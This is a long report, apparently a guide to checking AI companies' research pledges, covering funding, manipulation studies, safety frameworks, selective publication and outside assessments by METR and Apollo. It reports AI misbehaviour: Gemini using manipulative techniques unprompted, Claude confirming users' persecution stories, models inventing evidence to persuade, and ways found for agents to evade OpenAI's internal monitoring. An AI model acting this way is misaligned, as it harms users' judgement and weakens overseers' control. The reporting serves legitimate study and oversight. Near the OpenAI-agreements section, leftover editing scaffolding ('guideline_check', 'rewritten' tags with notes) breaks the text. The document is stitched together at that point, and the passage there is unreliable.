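OpenAI reported credits more clearly in August 2026, when it funded 14 policy projects. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) lists $1 million in research funding separately from up to $1 million in credits, so readers can calculate that the cash averages about $71,000 per project. OpenAI received more than 400 proposals. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027.

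Companies also announce the same money more than once. The foundation's $1 billion includes early spending from its $25 billion, and its second $50 million for community groups is part of the $1 billion. Adding the $25 billion, the $1 billion and the four amounts in the table above gives more than $26.5 billion, but counts some dollars three times. The foundation disclosed the first two overlaps, so this mistake would be more the reader's fault than the result of its wording. OpenAI was similarly open about the 14 projects. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents them as following through on a commitment from April, which makes them a later step in the same pledge.

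The most common problem in checking commitments on social risks is that programmes have mixed purposes. The 14 projects are supposed to promote economic opportunity and resilience, and some concern AI safety or how workers share in the gains. But researchers at Yonsei University in Seoul will use AI to study a different subject, analysing the records of South Korea's National Assembly to judge how well it oversees the government. By contrast, in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, OpenAI pledged $2 million in November for developing ways to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children. That is a five-hundredth of the cyberdefence figure, but far more of it fits the definition of a research commitment.

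| Pledge | Period | Credits or services included | Overlap with another figure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, $25 billion | None | No sign | With the $1 billion | Health and AI's risks |
| OpenAI Foundation, $1 billion | One year | No sign | With the $25 billion | Four areas, partly research |
| OpenAI, 14 projects | Six months | Yes, listed separately | Fulfils an earlier promise | Mixed, including research with AI |
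| Anthropic, research fund, $200 million | Not on its progress page | Not specified there | Develops the earlier grants | Economic policy research |
| Anthropic and Gates, $200 million | Four years | Yes, in the total | No sign | Mostly uses of AI |
| AI Safety Fund, over $10 million | Open-ended | No sign | With OpenAI's 2024 grants | Safety research |
| Google, Digital Futures, $20 million | None | No sign | No sign | Research on AI and society |

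A checker can compare such pledges by converting each one into cash per year for research on the risk in question. Anthropic's $200 million fund would provide $100 million a year over two years or $20 million a year over ten, minus anything it spends on running the policies being tested. The Gates partnership averages $50 million a year, but little or none of that would count. The foundation's $1 billion can't be converted until the foundation publishes what it spends on research within the resilience and jobs programmes.

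## Checking the published research: the example of manipulation

If a company promises to study a risk, the best evidence that it kept the promise is a study that other people can read. Manipulation is a useful test case because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published research on it, or on something close to it, since Sergey Brin asked about it in 2018. Independent researchers have also run large experiments, so a checker can see what the companies left out.

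Harmful manipulation is the use of an AI system to change people's beliefs or actions in ways that harm them, by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. Persuasion is broader and includes changing someone's mind with accurate facts and good arguments. It is also easier to measure, because researchers only have to ask people their opinion before and after a conversation. To study manipulation, researchers must also examine how the model changed people's opinions and, preferably, whether those people ended up worse off.

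### Google DeepMind's experiments

The most direct answer to Brin's question came from Google DeepMind in March 2026, almost eight years after his letter. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine experiments on the Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments had four steps:

1. Participants gave a starting opinion. They rated a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.
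2. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups. One group read cards that mostly argued for one side. The other two chatted with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For one of these groups, the researchers told Gemini to use particular manipulative techniques. For the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.
3. Participants gave their opinion again.
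4. They had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

Gemini had the most influence on financial decisions. Compared with the cards, both versions changed more people's minds about how to invest, and more people then staked a bonus on their choice. On public policy, both versions changed more opinions and led more people to agree to sign a petition, but they had no detectable effect on donations. Gemini was least effective on health, where it didn't detectably change what people did.

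The researchers also used an AI model to check Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. Gemini used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a goal. The lower figure is probably more worrying for ordinary users, because it means Gemini sometimes used manipulative techniques without being asked to.

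But using more of these techniques mostly didn't make Gemini more effective. The clearest exceptions were that, with the manipulative instructions, it strengthened more people's existing views on investing and reversed more people's choice of supplement. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs and actions, while disparaging other people was correlated with more change in beliefs. These correlations are weak evidence because the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. They also adjusted the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, so citations should use the corrected version.

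The experiments are strong evidence that Gemini can influence people, but weaker evidence that manipulation made it more influential. Gemini may have done better than the cards partly because a conversation holds people's attention better, as the researchers suggest for finance. They couldn't ethically expose anyone to real harm, so the funds and supplements were fictional and participants risked only small bonuses. Each person also had just one text conversation, which is very different from months with an AI companion. The results for India differed from those for Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tested only Americans could easily misjudge the risk elsewhere.

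### What OpenAI and Anthropic studied

OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab to study emotional reliance. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of loneliness, affection or dependence, without any person reading the text. They also collected 4,076 survey responses and ran a 28-day trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT, some with text and some with voice. A person who depends on a chatbot may be easier to manipulate, but reliance and manipulation are different subjects, and the researchers didn't test whether ChatGPT changed anyone's beliefs or decisions.

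Most users in the sample talked to ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The heaviest users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less contact with other people. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT made them lonely, since lonely people may talk to it more. The trial can't show which explanation is right either, because the researchers varied the model and the instructions but not how long each person talked. Their survey also had a sampling problem, because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although the voice mode they were studying had started on phones.

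In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*. Participants in the study rated their agreement with a claim, read a short argument written by a person or a model, and rated the claim again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, were about as persuasive as arguments written by people. The model's most persuasive arguments came from a prompt that let it invent evidence. The study tested only single messages, so it didn't show how persuasive a model is when it can answer objections.

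Anthropic later studied real conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), written by two researchers from Anthropic and two from outside. They used Clio, a privacy-preserving tool, to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three dangers: that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the first danger were the most common, occurring in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Some people who had sent such messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

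Two of the findings were uncomfortable for Anthropic. Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had chosen to rate. The researchers can't explain the rise, but mention that the people giving feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with such cases a thumbs-up more often than average. This matters because companies use people's ratings to train models, and so may reward the behaviour that worried the researchers.

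The Claude study is better evidence about everyday use than an experiment with invented supplements. But the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user did next. Agreeing with someone's false belief also differs from steering them towards a hidden goal, and of the three companies, only Google tested that kind of manipulation.

### What independent researchers found

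*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest independent experiments, which involved 76,977 people. The researchers, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute and several universities, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to the prompt up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the person and using a larger model mattered less.

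The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Anthropic had found a hint of this with its prompt that allowed invented evidence, but no company had reported the pattern on a similar scale. Google DeepMind's later experiments couldn't have revealed it, because factual errors weren't among the eight techniques they counted. A model that used false statistics in a calm and friendly tone might therefore show little manipulation on Google's measure. In reviewing earlier work, Akbulut and colleagues cite the British paper for its finding that replies rich in facts are persuasive, but leave out its finding that the facts became less reliable.

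Companies' results also go out of date. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. A company would mislead its readers if it still cited Anthropic's 2024 result as evidence that models are only about as persuasive as people.

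Outsiders can run experiments like these, which require only a model and paid participants, but nearly all the evidence about real use comes from the companies' own papers.

| Study | Evidence | What it measured | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Nine experiments, 10,101 people | Manipulative techniques, changed beliefs and actions | No count of false claims; little at stake |
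| Phang and colleagues, OpenAI and MIT | 3 million conversations, 4,076 survey responses, trial of 981 people | Emotional reliance and well-being | No test of changed beliefs |
| Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic and outsiders | 1.5 million conversations | Potential to distort beliefs, judgements and actions | Little evidence of what users did next |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, independent | Three experiments, 76,977 people | Persuasion and accuracy | Political issues only |

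### Manipulation in safety frameworks

A company can publish a study of manipulation without promising to do anything about the results. Readers can look for such a promise in the company's safety framework.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) tracked persuasion as a risk. Its highest risk level for persuasion was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in version 2, dated 15 April 2025, which kept three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Version 2 also added a list of "research categories" for risks that still needed better tests, but persuasion isn't on it.

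OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The company said in its announcement that it would handle the risk through its rules for how models should behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the new version as a whole, and that some praised its clearer categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the argument about persuasion unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but thought this didn't excuse OpenAI from responding too.

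Manipulation rarely causes a single disaster with a death toll. That is a reason to measure it differently, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left it off a list meant for risks that nobody yet knew how to test. The change also affected research, because OpenAI no longer had to rate each new model for persuasion under the framework, as it had done for GPT-4o in 2024.

Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite approach and announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a representative who said the company had developed new tests, some with human participants. The details of that work are in the experiments published the following March.

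Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this level "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. A model would reach it if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google would then have to make a documented case that the remaining risk was acceptable before releasing the model to the public.

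The framework doesn't give a number for "substantially". Akbulut and colleagues report how much more often people changed their minds after talking to Gemini than after reading cards, but an outsider can't tell how large that difference would have to be to count as substantial. Version 3.1 added a lower level, for significant but not severe harm, to some risk categories but not to manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, describes the new version as an improvement but criticises it for still relying on the company's own judgement.

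According to Anthropic's July 2026 progress page, the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation, but its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, covers the risk. Anthropic's announcement of that framework lists cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. Either Anthropic added manipulation to the framework later or the announcement left it out. A checker could find out which by comparing dated copies of the framework.

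OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026 in a second document for regulators, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI sets out levels of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be for the other three risks, but does neither for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

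That argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, in which one operator might run hundreds of fake accounts that each look harmless. It is weaker for a model's basic ability to change minds, which both Google DeepMind and the British institute have measured in experiments.

Regulation is the most likely reason that both companies include manipulation in their compliance documents but not among the risk thresholds in their voluntary ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess harmful manipulation. METR's sample framework for systemic risks has the same four categories as OpenAI's new document. California's law defines catastrophic risk too narrowly to require companies to cover manipulation as such.

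| Framework | Version | Place of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 | Not a tracked or research category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Listed, without levels |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 | One exploratory level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | As described in July 2026 | No threshold |
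| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | As described in July 2026 | Covered |

In July 2026, version 3.1 was still the newest that Google DeepMind listed. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, so OpenAI's two documents apply side by side even though they treat manipulation differently. A checker who cites only one of them could report that OpenAI has dropped the risk or that OpenAI covers it, depending on the document.

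### Counting papers by subject

Research on one topic can't show whether a company neglects social risks in general. For that, a checker has to sort everything the company publishes by subject. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) did this for papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, covering five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

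They took most papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They used an AI model to help identify research on safety and reliability and sort it into eight types. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. They then searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas where they thought AI products carried high risks.

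Only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers, or 4%, matched any of these areas. The universities' share was slightly higher, at 6% (217 of 3,578). The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those on making models more capable, not just their safety research. The table shows the results for four of the eight areas, with shares calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Area | Companies | Universities |
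|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, flattery and related behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Accuracy | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| All eight areas | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |

The companies and the universities devoted about the same tiny share of their papers to persuasion, so commercial interest can't fully explain the neglect. It more plausibly explains the other rows. The companies gave a smaller share than the universities to misinformation and medicine but twice as large a share to accuracy, and customers quickly notice when a chatbot is inaccurate.

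The researchers blame commercial incentives and an interest in distant catastrophes for the companies' focus on models before release. They found that ethics and bias are now studied mainly by academics. But safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%), so the companies weren't neglecting safety as a whole. They mostly studied how to train and test models, and much less often what happened once people were using them.

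The keyword search is imprecise. To find research on behaviour, the researchers searched for words such as "persuasive", "sycophancy", "addictive" and "reward-hacking", but not "manipulation" or "dependence". Their search would have counted Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments only as finance research, because the abstract contains the word "finance" and none of the behaviour terms. It would have missed OpenAI's work with MIT, because the title and abstract contain none of the search terms. It would have found the study of Claude users only because the abstract contains the word "sycophantic". The search terms also include reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing its task, and which often has nothing to do with influencing people. The search could also overstate the amount of research on harm, since only 26% of the medical papers counted as safety research.

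The researchers write that they drew 1,178 safety papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI, but the two totals in their table add up to 8,261. The difference is exactly 1,178, so they may have counted the safety papers twice. This doesn't affect the 4%, which they calculated from separate totals adjusted for authorship.

The count also ends too early to include most of the studies described above. Even a newer count would give an experiment with 10,000 people the same weight as a short blog post. Counting is a good way to find subjects on which a company has published almost nothing, but when there are a few papers on a subject, it is better to read them.

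### Selective publication

A company that publishes little on a subject may still have done the research and kept the results. Strauss and colleagues found signs that both companies and universities published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They point out that the company's staff now also build the Gemini products, and cite a press report that it may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Research held back for those reasons would be about how to build AI, and hiding research on harm would be more serious for someone checking a promise to study it.

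Late in 2025, the magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic damage AI might do, such as replacing jobs. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* says WIRED's report relied on four people familiar with the matter. At least two members of the economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who quit in September after concluding that it had become hard to publish high-quality research. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* says he told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that he now works at METR.

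After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. OpenAI responded to the report by saying that its economists publish rigorous work, that it had hired a chief economist, and that the team now studied a wider range of subjects, including AI's effects on society.

OpenAI didn't answer the main complaint in its reply. The company already had its chief economist in April 2025, months before Cunningham left, and a larger team can still be under pressure to avoid bad news. Kwon's memo contains no instruction to hide results, though researchers could take it as a hint that findings without a solution were unwelcome. However, the accounts come partly from people who had fallen out with the company, and none of the three summaries includes an example of a finished study that OpenAI refused to release.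 There is good reason to believe some of its economists felt pressure, but not enough public evidence to show that the company suppressed a particular result.

OpenAI has since brought in university economists as part-time "economists in residence" who lead their own projects. This could help, because a professor with another job has less to lose by objecting, but that depends on whether their contracts let them publish without OpenAI's approval.

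All three companies have published results they might have preferred not to find. OpenAI reported the link between heavy use and dependence, Google DeepMind reported the manipulative replies that nobody had requested, and Anthropic reported the high ratings for potentially harmful conversations. These papers show that the companies don't suppress all unfavourable results, but not what else the companies found. OpenAI's paper also came out before most of the events that WIRED described.

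Companies also have ordinary reasons for not publishing. A study may have too few participants or a mistake in the analysis, or its author may leave before finishing it. The following evidence would help separate such cases from suppression:

| Evidence | Would suggest suppression | Would suggest editorial choice |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every study the company started | Missing studies mostly had unwelcome results | Missing studies had mixed results |
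| Reviewers' written reasons | Damage to reputation, sales or lobbying | Weak methods, privacy or security |
| Time spent in review | Unwelcome results waited much longer | Similar delays for similar studies |
| Earlier drafts | Findings softened without new analysis | Changes that correct errors |
| Authors' rights | No permission to publish elsewhere | Freedom to publish without the company's name |

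The list of studies is the most important item, because the others are hard to interpret without it. Suppose a company finishes 20 studies, ten with welcome results and ten with unwelcome ones, and publishes eight of the first ten and three of the second. If it chose which 11 to publish without regard to their results, it would publish three or fewer of the unwelcome studies only about 3.5% of the time. That would be a reason for suspicion, but not proof, since the unwelcome studies might also have been weaker, and an outsider would have to read the drafts to check.

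Companies could create such a list cheaply by registering every study in advance. Sharing control of studies with outside researchers would also help. MIT researchers described the ChatGPT trial in full in a paper of their own, so OpenAI would have found it harder to hide that result than one known only to its staff.

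## What outside assessors can see and say

An assessor with inside access can look at records that scorecards and compute audits don't cover, such as the list of every study a company started. How much the public learns depends on the agreement between the assessor and the company, so it makes sense to read its terms before the findings.

METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research shows what inside access can add. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at released models could argue that the pace of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump. METR also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. With those included, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Even METR's team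 had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Readers can't retrace most of METR's reasoning. METR discloses in the first paragraph of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers who accept the conclusions therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which makes its independence important.

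### Five questions about independence

1. **Who pays?** Count free use of the company's models as well as money, and the prospect of a later job or contract. A cooling-off period, during which an assessor may not go to work for the company, reduces the temptation of the job.
2. **Who sets the scope?** A company can choose an excellent assessor and give it an unimportant question.
3. **Who sees the raw data?** Transcripts, logs and individual survey answers are better evidence than a summary that the company wrote.
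4. **Who can delay or edit the report?** A right to remove trade secrets is much weaker than a right to approve the conclusions.
5. **What happens in a dispute?** Find out whether the assessor may tell the public that the company refused a request, and whether the company can simply end the access.

What an assessor can see and say can differ a lot, even for one assessor in one year, so readers can't judge from METR's name alone how free it was to write a report. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies provided internal models and approved which non-public information could appear. In the November study, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR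 could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models and free tokens (the units they charge by), according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### OpenAI's four agreements

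OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are fairly good on publication but weak on scope. Apollo will test four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers and that monitoring would detect a model reasoning about doing so. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. METR may set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

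Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check was central to the Anthropic plan that Sam Altman had promised to match, and it matters most to someone checking a research promise. All four assessors could do excellent work without learning whether OpenAI is studying job loss at all. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring, but they haven't settled the scope.

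OpenAI also limits who the assessors can talk to. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. Still, an employee who thought the company was suppressing a study would probably hesitate to report it through a process that alerts the company first.

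Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the arrangement makes it easy to hide things. OpenAI said it fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. They may hold a grudge, but Apollo's own announcement includes the restriction on contacts, so their objection doesn't depend on trusting them. Even if the firings were justified, they could also make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

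Apollo's publication terms are better than those METR accepted in June. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI provides a "formal attestation" or Apollo can establish the information independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a team abandoned a test after bad early results, Apollo could publish this after finding the records or getting OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how this limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, though perhaps not what. Transluce has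 less freedom because it can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the article criticises are public. The article also reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. These are legitimate reasons, but Apollo would have trouble telling whether OpenAI was using them honestly.

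Goodfire has a more unusual conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites press reports that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence of independence. But an assessor has a financial reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it, and a cooling-off period for individual employees wouldn't remove that incentive.

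` requirement's surrounding notes, not the prose.
- The definition of Redwood Research and the phrase "Before these agreements" stay because they give the reader needed context.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Even a short assessment inside a company can be useful. Before these agreements, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that the researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. Outsiders could hardly have found this gap by reading OpenAI's published policies. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

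But lack of time limits what assessors can find. Three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in that summer had six days in total at OpenAI. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, and described the agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than those of human researchers.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

By mid-October, METR had employee-level access to Anthropic for six researchers, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. This is good evidence that Anthropic began carrying out its promise of embedded evaluators within about a month of making it.

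METR's autumn reports on Anthropic are not evidence of further progress. METR arranged its October review before Anthropic announced the new access, and the reviewers didn't have it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work behind METR's November study began "well before and is separate from" the embedded programme. A checker should wait for a report from the embedded team, then see whether it covers commitments or only how models behave.

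Security specialists quoted by Global Security Mag disagreed about the size of the team. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the access "the best news I've seen all week". Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed it too, but argued that six people can't audit a leading AI developer and would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. His objection matters less for narrow questions, such as whether a promised study of manipulation exists, who works on it and why it hasn't appeared. Six people could easily find that out if Anthropic let them ask.

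### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues claim by claim about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR reviewed several of these arguments in 2026, and its reviews are among the best public examples of an outsider testing a company's reasoning against non-public evidence.

The first, in March, concerned a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. METR saw an unredacted version and other internal material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic revised the report, and METR published a review of each version, so readers can see what changed.

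METR (2026) was much more critical in May. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, for several reasons:

- The sample was too small.
- The questions didn't offer enough gradations between answers.
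- The framing of the survey was a problem.
- Earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The small sample and the missing answer could both hide disagreement. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 20 say no. If 14% of all its researchers thought it could, a sample of 20 would miss every one of them about 5% of the time, so the survey can't rule out that a sizeable minority disagrees. If one of the 20 had left the question blank instead of answering no, that person might have been the only one who would have said yes.

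METR also thought that Anthropic's overall argument did not account for the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

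In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing.

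Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

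METR's reason for agreeing matters because a low risk that depends on good safeguards could stay low as models improve, but one that depends on the models' limited ability probably won't. Anthropic could truthfully write that METR agreed with its rating, but a reader who saw only that sentence would get the wrong idea of what METR thought of the research behind the rating.

Anthropic's August report also had a section on automated research, which METR reviewed in November with much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR itself used staff polls in the accompanying study. Employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive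 on average, while benchmark scores were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for experiments. But the gap is a good reason not to measure the company's progress by what staff say about their productivity.

In these reviews, METR examined only some sections of the reports. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models. Anthropic had missed the problem in its February report, and METR's review of the section on automated research did not check for it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to appoint directors, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not done so by August.

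### Access for social research

Anthropic has piloted a way for outside researchers to study how people use Claude without seeing any conversations. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the pilot, which had three partners: a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR. Anthropic already had relationships with all three.

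The pilot used Anthropic Insights, a tool based on the Clio system, and had five main steps:

1. Each partner wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as whether the assistant ever disagrees with the user.
2. The partner tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and revised them.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff checked the final questions. Claude then read about 250,000 conversations for each partner, from April and May 2026.
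4. The tool counted the answers to multiple-choice questions and grouped the open-ended ones into clusters, each with a short description. It dropped clusters that included too few people or conversations.
5. Anthropic's staff reviewed the clusters and gave the partners the results, which the partners had about 60 days to analyse.

Anthropic paid for the runs. It could review the partners' drafts for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the partners were free to publish inconvenient findings. It redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of each partner's clusters, mostly to hide how users had got around its safeguards, and gave a brief reason each time. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading results. Anthropic published the data the partners received, so other researchers can check the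 partners' interpretations.

Specialists at Imperial College London tested the privacy protections by spending two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters. They failed, although they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. This weakens the argument that privacy makes all outside research on conversations impossible.

The main scientific limitation is that the partners can't check Claude's reading of the conversations against the originals. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires one, and that its descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems. These errors won't necessarily make the company look better, but they could still ruin a study of something rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves manipulation, and Claude detects every case but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. In a sample of 250,000, it would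 flag 250 real cases and about 5,000 false ones. Partners can estimate the error rate by reading WildChat conversations themselves, but Claude's users may behave differently.

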